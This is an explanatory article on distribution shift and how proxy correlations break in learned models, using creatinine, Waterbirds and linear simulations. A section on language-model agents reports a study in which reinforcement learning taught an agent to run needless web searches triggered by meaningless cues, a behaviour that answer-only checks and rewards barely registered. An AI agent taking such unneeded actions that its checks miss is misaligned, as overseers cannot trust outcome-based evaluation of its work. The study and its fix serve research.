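# Distribution shift and the breakdown of proxy correlations in learned models

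## Proxies, correlations and kinds of distribution shift

In statistics and machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. A learned model is a prediction rule that a computer fits to past examples, so it depends on whatever regularities those examples contain. Many of these regularities are indirect, meaning that the model predicts one thing from another that tends to accompany it. Such a rule can work for years and then fail within days when the two things are no longer correlated. Hospitals have had this problem with their automatic warning systems. Investors face a related problem, in which their own trades also change the relations they rely on.

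### A blood test as a proxy

Doctors judge a patient's kidneys largely by a blood test for creatinine, a waste product of muscle. They use it to estimate the filtration rate, the volume of fluid that the kidneys clean per minute. Measuring that rate directly takes a continuous infusion into a vein and carefully timed blood and urine samples, which makes it laborious, costly and often impractical, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. The creatinine test is cheap and gives much of the same information. A healthy body produces creatinine at a steady rate and the kidneys remove it at the same rate, so creatinine builds up in the blood when filtration falls.

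Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will die before they leave. The target, Y, is the quantity the model should predict, in this case death in hospital. A proxy, X, is an observed variable that the model uses because it carries information about something unobserved that matters for the target. Here, the model uses serum creatinine as a proxy for the kidneys' filtration rate. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) uses "proxy" in this sense and gives laboratory measurements as an example. If a model has several inputs, X can stand for all of them together.

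An environment is a setting, such as a hospital or a year, with its own joint distribution of inputs and target. Differences between years can make a model less accurate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model trained on intensive-care data from 2008–2010 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it.

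A proxy breaks when its relation to what it stands for changes after training. For example, blood creatinine is a proxy for how well the kidneys filter, but trimethoprim, a common antibiotic, blocks one of the routes by which the kidneys excrete it. *The Metabolism of Creatinine and Its Usefulness to Evaluate Kidney Function* (Ávila, Mora Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drug raises blood creatinine by 15% to 30% while directly measured filtration stays the same. If many patients on a ward have just started the drug, a model that relies on creatinine and was trained before then would overstate their risk.

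### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and target. It splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

P(X) is how common each input value is, and P(Y | X) is how likely each outcome is among patients with that value. Their product is the joint distribution P(X, Y), which also equals P(Y) P(X | Y). Researchers sort distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

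Covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but what counts as a pedestrian does not. Covariate shift can still cause errors, because a model fits P(Y | X) closely only where it had training examples. For example, a straight line that matches a curve well for creatinine values between 1 and 2 may be far off at 6.

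Label shift changes P(Y) but not P(X | Y), as when a disease becomes rarer but looks the same in each person who has it. For example, a shadow on a chest X-ray might appear in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, half of the patients with the shadow have it. If one in a hundred has pneumonia, only about 8% of the patients with the shadow do. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) mentions a chest X-ray model that transferred poorly between hospitals with different rates and types of pneumonia. Only the difference in rates is label shift, because another type of pneumonia may look different on an X-ray, which would change P(X | Y).

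Concept shift changes P(Y | X), as on the trimethoprim ward, where the same creatinine reading now goes with healthier kidneys. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) both use the term only when P(X) stays fixed, but a broader usage covers any change in P(Y | X). By that definition, the pneumonia example is both a label shift and a concept shift. The broader usage suits proxies better because whatever breaks a proxy usually changes its distribution too. Trimethoprim, for example, both raises creatinine readings and changes what they indicate about kidney function.

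No law of biology has to change for concept shift to occur. Let U be something that the model does not observe, such as whether the patient takes trimethoprim. In environment e,

P_e(Y | X) = Σ_u P(Y | X, U = u) P_e(U = u | X)

Even if the first factor in the sum is the same everywhere, P_e(Y | X) changes if more patients take the drug this year, because the second factor changes. Zuo and Wang use the same identity for cases where a model observes only some of the target's causes. The kind of shift therefore depends on which inputs the model has. For a model that also has the prescription record, wider use of trimethoprim is only a covariate shift.

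Real events rarely involve only one kind of distribution shift. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm because, according to Finlayson and colleagues, Covid-19 had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a concept shift. But *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* found that the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% around the first local Covid-19 cases, while the number of patients fell by 35%. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* offers two explanations. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and dataset shift may have made the alarm less reliable. We can't tell from alert counts how much each contributed. An alert depends only on the inputs,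 so a surge of alerts under an unchanged threshold shows that P(X) changed, but we need outcome data to tell whether P(Y | X) changed as well.

### Correlation and slope

People often describe a broken proxy by saying that "the correlation broke down". The phrase hides a distinction. The correlation coefficient, r, measures how tightly two variables follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The regression slope, b, is how much Y rises on average for each extra unit of X. Both come from the covariance, which is the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means:

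r = cov(X, Y) / (sd(X) sd(Y)), b = cov(X, Y) / var(X), and so r = b · sd(X) / sd(Y)

Here sd is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, and var is its square. The last equation shows that r depends on how widely X varies, which is unrelated to how X and Y are linked.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Y is the length of a hospital stay, that each extra mg/dl of creatinine goes with two more days, and that other factors scatter stays around that line with a standard deviation of two days. The correlation between creatinine and Y is 0.71 on a mixed ward, where creatinine has a standard deviation of 1 mg/dl, and 0.24 on a ward where patients are more alike and the standard deviation is 0.25. The slope is 2 on both wards, so a model that uses it is just as accurate on the second ward as on the first, even though the correlation is two thirds lower.

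The opposite case, in which the correlation holds but the slope changes, is worse. Some laboratories report creatinine in μmol/l instead of mg/dl, and 1 mg/dl is about 88 μmol/l. Switching to μmol/l leaves the correlation unchanged but divides the correct slope by about 88. A model that keeps the old slope would add 200 days to the forecast for a patient at 100 μmol/l, when it should add a little over two.

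How bad an error looks also depends on the metric. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between prediction and target; in the example it is 4 on both wards. For yes-or-no targets, a common metric is AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can keep an excellent AUC while every risk it predicts is far too high.

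### Non-causal, unstable, harmful

Ordinary training picks the predictor f with the smallest average loss on the n training examples:

minimise (1/n) Σ_i loss(f(x_i), y_i)

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). With squared differences as the loss, it minimises mean squared error (MSE) on the training data. The formula has no term for why an input helps prediction, so it treats causes and proxies the same way.

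ERM picks up some spurious correlations, which are associations that help prediction in training but do not come from a cause of the target and may not last. In the standard example, nearly all waterbirds in a training set of bird photographs appear in front of water, so a classifier can identify them by the background, but this fails for a duck on a lawn. The literature uses the term loosely. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it in one place as association without causation and in another as non-causal correlation that changes between training and test data. Under the first definition, a spurious correlation can still hold in the test data.

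An invariant predictor avoids the risk by using only inputs whose relation to the target Y is the same in all training environments. For a set of inputs V, the condition is P_e(Y | V) = P_e′(Y | V) for every pair of training environments e and e′. Such a set may not exist, and if it does, the relation may still change in a new environment.

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up three separate claims about a proxy X and its target Y. The first is that their correlation is not causal, meaning that changing X by hand would not change Y. Trimethoprim comes close to that experiment, since it changes creatinine without changing filtration. The second is that the correlation is unstable, meaning that P(Y | X) differs between environments. The third is that the proxy harms prediction, meaning that a model fitted with X has a larger error than one fitted without it in the same environment.

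A non-causal input is not necessarily unstable, and an unstable input is not necessarily harmful. Zuo and Wang showed this in a small linear simulation with one hidden and one observed cause of the target, and a proxy that reflects both causes. When they made the observed cause more variable, the relation of the target to the observed cause and the proxy together did not change, although the proxy causes nothing. When they shifted the average of the hidden cause, no selection of observed inputs kept a fixed relation to the target, and even the observed cause became unstable as a predictor. The model with the proxy still had lower error than the one without it, because the proxy moved with the hidden cause and captured part of the change. The proxy became harmful only when they added enough noise to it. These counterexamples are enough to refute the two implications, but a designed simulation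 is little evidence of how common each case is elsewhere.

### How a proxy fails

Added noise is the simplest failure. Ostermann and Joannidis (2016) point out in *Acute kidney injury 2016* that bilirubin and certain drugs interfere with some laboratory methods for measuring creatinine. There is also no standard method across laboratories. If the errors vary between patients and roughly cancel out, the average reading stays right but each reading is less reliable. The best slope of Y on X then becomes flatter, and a model that keeps the old, steeper slope responds too strongly to random variation.

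When the link between a proxy and what it stands for changes, the readings shift in one direction, and averaging over more patients reduces noise but doesn't correct the shift. Trimethoprim, for example, raises creatinine. Muscle wasting lowers it, because less muscle makes less creatinine, so a wasted patient with failing kidneys can have a reassuring result. Excess fluid also lowers it by diluting the blood. Ostermann and Joannidis cite a trial analysis in which correcting for fluid revealed or reclassified kidney injury in up to 18% of patients. New equipment can also change the link. Finlayson and colleagues note that when hospitals adopted more sensitive tests for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, a detectable level no longer meant what it had.

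An accurate value can also be out of date. Creatinine may take 24 to 36 hours to rise after a definite kidney injury, since the body clears it far more slowly once filtration drops, so even a fresh sample can reflect the previous day's kidney function. If the newest result on file is from the previous morning, its staleness (the age of an input value when the model uses it) adds to that delay.

The last kind of failure comes from the model's own use. *Performative Prediction* (2020) uses the term *performative prediction* for predictions that change the distribution of the outcome they predict because people or systems act on them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this as a distribution shift caused by deployment, and writes D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel,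 Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical cases. In one, a model warns of septic shock, clinicians treat the patient and prevent it, and the model then appears to have overestimated the risk. In the other, a model gives certain transplant patients with lung failure less than a 10% chance of survival. Doctors then withhold a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, more of these patients die, and retraining lowers the estimate further.

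When people act on a model's predictions, a proxy's relation to the outcome can change even if the proxy still measures the same thing. Creatinine can track kidney filtration as well as ever while its relation to death changes, because staff now treat patients with high values sooner. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* traces the problem to the training data, which come from patients whose doctors had no model to act on. Similarly, in finance, a forecast of a share price leads to trades that move the price.

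## Why training makes models depend on proxies

Ordinary training can make a model depend on a proxy for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. The true cause of the target may be missing from the inputs, which makes the proxy the best information available. The training data may be too limited to distinguish a rule based on the proxy from one based on the cause. Or the model may rely on the proxy because the training method learns it first, even though the cause is in the data and predicts the target perfectly.

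### The cause is not in the data

The hospital's records include creatinine levels but not the filtration rate itself. The best possible predictor built from these records would use creatinine, so more data or a better training method would not remove the model's dependence on it. Dropping creatinine would make the model less accurate for as long as creatinine tracks filtration. Depending on it is a mistake only if that relation changes, and no one can tell from past records whether it will.

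*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this case from perception tasks, in which the input alone determines the label. A photograph of a face shows hair colour, so a model that classifies people as blond or not blond needs no other clue. Yet models that learn this task from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with very few blond men, typically use gender as a clue, and a missing cause can't explain why.

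### The data fit more than one rule

In early 20th-century Germany, a horse named Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language. Calculating and watching the trainer would have produced the same answers, so the exhibitions could not show which Hans was doing. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on spurious correlations, uses the horse as an analogy for machine learning. It calls a dataset underspecified when several hypotheses fit it equally well, which often happens when data are limited.

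A feature can fit the training data as well as a real cause does purely by chance. Suppose a dataset has ten patients and 10,000 yes-or-no features that are as random as coin flips. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the outcome in all ten patients, so about ten of them will match it perfectly. With 20 patients, the expected number of perfect matches falls to about 0.01.

More data selected in the same way does not help if the selection created the correlation. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests language models on such a correlation, using a training set of 4,038 restaurant reviews in which every positive review mentions the ambiance and no negative review does. A model can label all of them correctly by judging the sentiment or by checking whether the review mentions the ambiance. The model learned to predict a positive review whenever the ambiance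 was mentioned, which fails on test reviews such as complaints about the ambiance. Because both rules fit all the training reviews, the choice between them came from the training method and from what the model had learned before.

### Gradient descent learns large features first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first, and often to neglect more complex patterns that predict better. Ye and colleagues trace the evidence for it to work from 2020. Shah and colleagues showed that a network can rely on a simple feature and entirely ignore a more informative one. Geirhos and colleagues described image classifiers that recognise objects more by texture than by shape.

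A logistic regression with two features is enough to show how this happens. The label Y is +1 or −1, equally often. The true feature Z has size 1 and always agrees with the label, so Z = Y. The proxy X has size 10 and agrees with the label in 95% of cases, so it equals 10Y in those cases and −10Y in the other 5%, the exceptions. The model computes a score and predicts its sign:

s = w_X X + w_Z Z, with loss log(1 + exp(−Y s))

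Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero. At each step it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the average loss, in proportion to how steeply the loss falls (the gradient). At zero weights, the size of each gradient is half the average product of the feature and the label:

for X: ½ × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10) = 4.5

for Z: ½ × 1 = 0.5

With a learning rate (step size) of η, the weights after one step are 4.5η for the proxy and 0.5η for the true feature. The proxy then contributes 45η to the score, 90 times the true feature's 0.5η. In the exceptions, the two contributions have opposite signs, so the model misclassifies all of them.

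A feature's size affects its contribution twice, because it scales the gradient that sets the weight and the weight then multiplies the feature. The factor of 90 is therefore 10² × (0.95 − 0.05). Even if the proxy agreed with the label only 51% of the time, it would contribute twice as much as the true feature after one step. A proxy of size 1 that agreed 95% of the time would contribute slightly less than the true feature, and the model would be right even when the proxy disagreed with the label. A feature's size can depend on the choice of units, such as μmol/l or mg/dl for creatinine.

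Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result for an idealised neural network. If a share α of the training examples agree with the proxy, the network learns the proxy first when

(strength of the proxy) × (2α − 1) > strength of the true feature

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) leaves "strength" undefined, but squared size plays that role in the two-feature example, where the condition is 90 > 1. The paper also reports the scores of an image classifier during training on Waterbirds, the benchmark of bird photographs described earlier. The scores for backgrounds alone converged much faster than those for birds alone. Networks are not linear, but the paper cites several results that a linear function approximates them well early in training, the phase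 that matters here.

### What further training repairs

In the two-feature example, further training reduces the model's dependence on the proxy slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01, the proxy's weight approaches 0.29 within about 50 steps. The model then gives the proxy's answer a probability of about 95%, which is the best it could do with the proxy alone. By then the gradient for the true feature has fallen from 0.5 to less than 0.1, because the model already fits most cases well. The true feature's weight has to reach about 1.8 before the model classifies the exceptions correctly, which takes about 2,400 steps. The true feature's weight then keeps growing while the proxy's levels off near 0.15, so the proxy eventually has little effect on the model's predictions.

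With real data, a model can usually fit the exceptions, where the proxy disagrees with the label, by memorising them one by one. Every photograph, for example, has details that no other photograph shares, and the model can use these to identify it. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) simulated training with and without such example-specific noise, using a proxy that agreed with the label in 90% of cases. Without the noise, the model first learned the proxy and then moved to the true feature. With the noise, it memorised the exceptions and its training loss fell to zero, which left no error to push it towards the true feature. Its predictions on new data therefore followed the proxy.

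Puli and colleagues ran an experiment much like the two-feature example. Their proxy, also of size 10, agreed with the label in 90% of cases, and they added 298 noise features. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the proxy agreed with the label in only 10% of cases. The model was 100% accurate in training but less than 40% accurate in the test, and its test accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. On new examples where the proxy disagreed with the label, it was right about 30% of the time.

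When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of the max-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. To reach a score of 1 on a case where the proxy is right, the model needs a weight of 1 on the true feature but only 0.1 on the proxy. Using the proxy can therefore keep the sum of squares smaller, even after adding small weights on many noise features to correct the cases where the proxy is wrong. Puli and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, so the usual explanation, that the model is too large, does not fully account for it.

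Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained a small network on fresh examples at every step so that it could not memorise them. Each example was a string of +1s and −1s. In one task the label was the product of ten of them, which is hard to learn, and the proxy was the product of four others. The network eventually learned the true rule perfectly even when the proxy agreed with it 99% of the time, but much more slowly than without a proxy. Some neurons specialised in the proxy early on, and most of them remained specialised in it after other neurons had learned the true rule.

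### Rescaling features and reweighting rare groups

If a model learns large features first, one remedy is to rescale them. Whitening transforms the inputs so that they have equal variance and are uncorrelated. In the two-feature example, the first gradient step after whitening would put all the weight on the true feature. After standardising, which only equalises the variances, the proxy would contribute 0.9 times as much as the true feature.

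In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) whitened the internal features of trained networks and then refitted only the last layer. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among groups defined by label and proxy value, such as waterbirds on land. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing and by 23.6 compared with standardising. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a language task in which the model judges how one sentence relates to another and negation words are the proxy. Whitening needs no information about the proxy, but it helps only if the proxy is among the features with large variance, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be among them.

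Reweighting changes the correlation between the proxy and the label. If each exception in the two-feature example counts 19 times, the proxy agrees with the label in half of the weighted data, so its first gradient is zero and the model starts by learning the true feature. The balance has to be nearly exact when the proxy is large. If each exception counts 15 times, the proxy still agrees with the label in 56% of the weighted data and contributes about 12 times as much as the true feature after one step.

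Reweighting in this way requires someone to label the proxy as well as the target, for example by recording the background of every bird photograph. Group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, needs these labels for the whole training set. Deep Feature Reweighting needs fewer, because it keeps a trained network and refits only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Qiu and colleagues explain that this can be enough because the proxy and the true feature sit in largely separate neurons, so refitting the last layer can reduce the weights on the proxy's neurons.

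Bayat and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds under different uses of group labels. Ordinary training reached 66.4% without any group labels and 72.6% when the labels were used only to choose the best version of the model. Group DRO, which used the labels throughout, reached 86.5%. Its average accuracy was lower, at 90.2% compared with 97.3% for ordinary training with labels for model choice, because the model stopped relying on a proxy that works for most birds.

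Other methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model, treats the examples with high loss as the exceptions, and trains a second model on them more often. Bayat and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% for JTT on Waterbirds, but the model was chosen using group labels. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested JTT without group labels and found 32.9%, against 32.2% for ordinary training. On CelebA, JTT did worse than ordinary training, at 42.1% against 50.5%. Li and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, whereas many studies start from pretrained ones, so the lack of group labels may explain only part of the gap between the two Waterbirds results for JTT.

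Using high early loss to guess which examples are exceptions to the proxy can fail completely if the model does not learn the proxy first. Qiu and colleagues showed this with a task in which a network learns the proxy and the true feature at the same time. Other methods can still work without group labels. Bayat and colleagues' method, which uses predictions on held-out examples to detect what a model has memorised, reached 88.1% on Waterbirds. Fazla and Hashemi scored the difficulty of proxy and true features separately and used the scores to select 10% of the training images. Ordinary training on this selection improved worst-group accuracy by about 11% on the same benchmark.

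Reweighting has limits even with perfect labels. It cannot help if the proxy always agrees with the label, as in the restaurant reviews, because there are no exceptions to give more weight. It corrects only the proxies that someone thought to label. It also loses its effect on a linear model if training continues until the loss is almost zero, because the model approaches the max-margin solution, which depends on which examples are in the data and not on how much each one counts. Removing surplus examples, penalising large model weights or stopping early can prevent this.

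### Generative classifiers

Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they learn P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input. Such a model can stop learning once a proxy fits most of the training data. A generative classifier learns P(X | Y), the probability of the whole input given each label, and picks the label under which the input is most likely. For a photo of a bird, it therefore has to model the bird as well as the background.

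Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on five benchmarks. They used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, for the four image tasks and a language model for the text task. They selected all models by accuracy on data like the training data, since developers rarely know in advance how the data will change. In the table, "hard cases" are the group with the lowest accuracy, data from a new hospital, or the region with the lowest accuracy in later satellite images, depending on the benchmark. The column for the best other method shows the highest score among ordinary training and three remedies, none of which used group labels.

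| Benchmark | Hard cases: ordinary training | Hard cases: best other method | Hard cases: generative | Familiar data: ordinary training | Familiar data: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type) | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
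| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

The generative classifier did best on the hard cases of all five benchmarks, but the margins differ widely. On CelebA, simply balancing the two hair colours did almost as well. On CivilComments, the classifier gained on the worst group but lost almost 11 points on familiar data. Its large gain on Waterbirds started from a very low baseline, and its result, 79.4%, is below the 86.5% that Bayat and colleagues report for Group DRO with labels.

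Li and colleagues tested several explanations. The gradient from the majority of examples soon vanished in the discriminative model for CivilComments, as it nearly does in the two-feature example, but not in the generative model. Larger discriminative image models did no better on Waterbirds. When a discriminative model for CivilComments was trained to predict the text of the comments as well as the label, its worst-group accuracy stayed at about 35%. Learning to model the text is therefore not enough, and the gain seems to come from modelling it separately for each label.

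The advantage of generative classifiers depends on how reliable the true feature is. In a simulation with a proxy that was right 90% of the time, a linear generative classifier ignored the proxy when the true feature had little noise. When Li and colleagues raised the standard deviation of that noise from 0.15 to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and hard cases. At that noise level, relying on the true feature alone gives the wrong answer in about 5% of cases, so the proxy adds real information and the problem starts to resemble one with a hidden cause. Generative classifiers also need a lot of computation, because they must evaluate the input once for every possible label, and diffusion models need many passes for each evaluation. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation "impractically high" at present.

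### Larger learning rates

A simpler option is to raise the learning rate, which makes each training step larger. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a range of learning rates on artificial and natural images. In the artificial sets, such as digits whose colour usually predicts the label, between 2.5% and 10% of the training examples were exceptions. Across datasets and network types, higher learning rates improved accuracy on test sets without the correlation, until training became unstable. Raising the learning rate worked as well as or better than changing the batch size, momentum, weight penalties or loss function. The main figures rescale each measure to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

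The proposed mechanism is an automatic form of reweighting. Large steps quickly produce large scores, so a model that relies on the proxy becomes confidently wrong on the exceptions. The logistic loss is large for confident errors and close to zero for confident correct answers. In the two-feature example, after one step with a learning rate of 0.01, the exceptions account for 9% of the total loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, they account for 96%, and the next step reduces the proxy's weight instead of increasing it.

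In line with this, Barsbey and colleagues found that networks did better on data without the correlation if the exceptions had made up a larger share of the loss at some point in training. This finding is itself only a correlation across training runs, and they say they are far from a complete explanation. The linear example can't settle the question, because without noise it reaches the same solution at both learning rates. Like explicit reweighting, a larger learning rate can help only if the data contains exceptions.

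### Language models that learn cues for tools

Language models can learn to rely on proxies when developers fine-tune them for a particular task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of how this happens and a method for removing the correlations without removing the factors behind them.

In agents, language models that can use tools such as web search, a proxy can affect what the model does before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tried out answers and received a reward when the final answer was correct. In each experiment, they added a meaningless cue to all the factual questions,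 such as a label naming a web index as the source. After training, they added the same cue to mathematics problems, where searching does not help, and compared the model's behaviour with and without it.

Adding the web-index label raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.7% to 22.6% on harder problems. Two other cues linked to search, a reference tag and an instruction on how to format the answer, raised it by 8 to 22 percentage points. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it, so a test that checks only final answers would barely detect the change in searching. The training reward had the same limitation, because it did not penalize needless searches when the answer was right.

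Adding programming cues to the mathematics problems in training had no comparable effect. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the model had learned each task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed at 45% to 50%. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since programming cues on the factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points. This makes it harder to separate the effect of the correlation in the training data from that of associations the model already had.

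Yang and colleagues also varied how strongly the formatting instruction correlated with factual questions. On the harder mathematics problems, the instruction increased needless searches by 21.7 points at a correlation of 100% and by about 12 points at 90% and 80%, but had no effect at 70%. Qiu and colleagues found a similar threshold in their simpler networks, where the delay in learning the true rule grew sharply once the proxy matched it often enough. However, Yang and colleagues tested the threshold with only one cue and ran each experiment once, with 30 training steps, so the exact threshold may differ in other agents.

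The remedy was to reward the decision about whether to call a tool as well as the answer. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by half a point. The effect of the cues on needless searches fell to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy on the mathematics problems did not fall. The judge supplies much the same information as group labels do for photographs, because it has to identify which questions need a search regardless of the cue.

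## How much error a broken proxy causes

The error caused by a broken proxy depends on how much weight the model gives the proxy and on how the proxy breaks. Both effects can be calculated exactly in Zuo and Wang's linear simulation, which has one hidden cause, one observed cause and a proxy that reflects both.

### A proxy for a hidden cause

The target Y has two causes, C1 and C2, and the proxy X depends on both of them:

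Y = C1 + C2 + ε_Y

X = C1 − C2 + ε_X

The causes and the noise terms ε_Y and ε_X are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model observes C2 and X but not C1. In the hospital, C1 could be loss of kidney function, C2 muscle wasting, X creatinine, and Y how ill the patient becomes. Both causes make the patient worse, but loss of kidney function raises creatinine while muscle wasting lowers it.

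Y has a variance of 3, so predicting the average for every patient gives an MSE of 3. The best predictor using only C2 is C2 itself, which leaves an error of C1 + ε_Y and so an MSE of 1 + 1 = 2.

X is useless by itself, because its covariance with Y is var(C1) − var(C2) = 0. It becomes useful in combination with C2. Adding C2 to X cancels the effect of wasting and leaves X + C2 = C1 + ε_X, which is a noisy reading of the hidden cause. Half of the variance of this reading is noise, so the best estimate of C1 is half the reading. The best predictor from both inputs is therefore

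Ŷ = C2 + ½(X + C2) = 1.5 C2 + 0.5 X

The predictor's error is ½C1 − ½ε_X + ε_Y, so its MSE is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5. Using the proxy reduces the MSE by 0.5.

### Noise in the proxy

Suppose that, after training, a substance in some patients' blood starts to interfere with the creatinine test and adds independent noise of variance d² to X. The model multiplies X by 0.5, so the noise adds 0.25d² to its MSE:

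MSE with C2 and X = 1.5 + d²/4

MSE with C2 alone = 2

Using the proxy increases the model's error once d² exceeds 2. When d² exceeds 6, the model does worse than predicting the average for everyone. At d = 4, its mean squared error is 5.5, compared with 2 for the model without the proxy.

Most of this added error comes from the outdated weight. Refitting the model on enough new outcomes would lower the weight on X to 1/(2 + d²) and bring the MSE to 2 − 1/(2 + d²). At d = 4, the weight would be 1/18 and the MSE would be 1.94. The loss of information therefore accounts for only 0.44 of the total increase of 4 in the MSE, and the outdated weight accounts for the other 3.56.

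A constant offset can add as much error as noise does. If a drug raises every patient's reading by 4, the predictions are all too high by 2, which adds 4 to the MSE. An offset is easier to repair, though, because subtracting one number corrects it.

The same pattern appears with yes-or-no outcomes. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken et al., 2019) simulated risk models whose single input had different amounts of measurement noise in training and in use. When the noise stayed the same, the predicted risks were well calibrated, meaning they matched the observed frequencies. When the noise increased, the average AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.655, and the Brier score (the MSE of predicted probabilities) rose from 0.204 to 0.257. About half of the simulated patients had the outcome, and predicting a 50% risk for everyone would have scored 0.25. The model still ranked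 patients better than chance, but its probabilities were less accurate than that constant guess.

The old weight on a proxy becomes wrong even when the proxy is measured more precisely. In the linear example, removing the noise ε_X from the proxy lowers the MSE from 1.5 to 1.25, but refitting the model would lower it to 1. In the simulations by Luijken and colleagues, more precise measurement raised the average AUC from 0.655 to 0.745, but the predicted risks were much too close to the average.

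*Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) extended this work to models that predict when an event will happen. Its practical example was a diabetes model that was tested with measured height and weight but that clinics might use with self-reported values. The simulations measured accuracy with an index that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for giving everyone the average risk. The index was 0.17 when the measurement stayed the same and fell as low as −0.17 when the measurement's noise, offset or scale changed, although the AUC never fell below 0.58.

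### The general condition

Zuo and Wang's own experiment differs from the calculation above because they trained on environments that already contained shifts. There were 20 environments for each of three changes: a higher mean of C1, extra noise in C2 and extra noise in X. The strength of each change ranged from 0 to 4. Zuo and Wang show that including X increases the error in environment e exactly when

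s_X² − s_2² > [2 + (2 − b)(m_e − m_0)²] / b

Here s_X² and s_2² are the variances of X and C2 in that environment, and b is the model's weight on X. The mean of C1 is m_e in that environment and m_0 in the pooled training data.

The left side measures how noisy the proxy is. Subtracting the variance of C2 from the variance of X leaves the variance of C1, which is always 1 in this experiment, plus the variance of the proxy's own noise. More noise in X raises the left side and can make the proxy harmful.

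A larger b lowers the limit on the right side, so it takes less noise to make the proxy harmful when the model relies on it more. If the mean of C1 is the same as in training, the proxy becomes harmful at d² = 2 when b = ½ and at d² = 6 when b = ¼. The limit rises with the squared difference between m_e and m_0, because X captures part of any change in the mean of the hidden cause.

In the pooled training data, X is noisier than in the simple example, so its weight is about 0.46 instead of 0.5. The proxy becomes harmful at about d² = 3.9 instead of 2. The smaller weight alone would raise this threshold only to 2.4. The rest of the increase comes from the mean of C1, which is 0.67 in the pooled data but 0 in the environments with a noisy proxy. Both models are therefore fitted to the wrong average for those environments, and X corrects part of the error.

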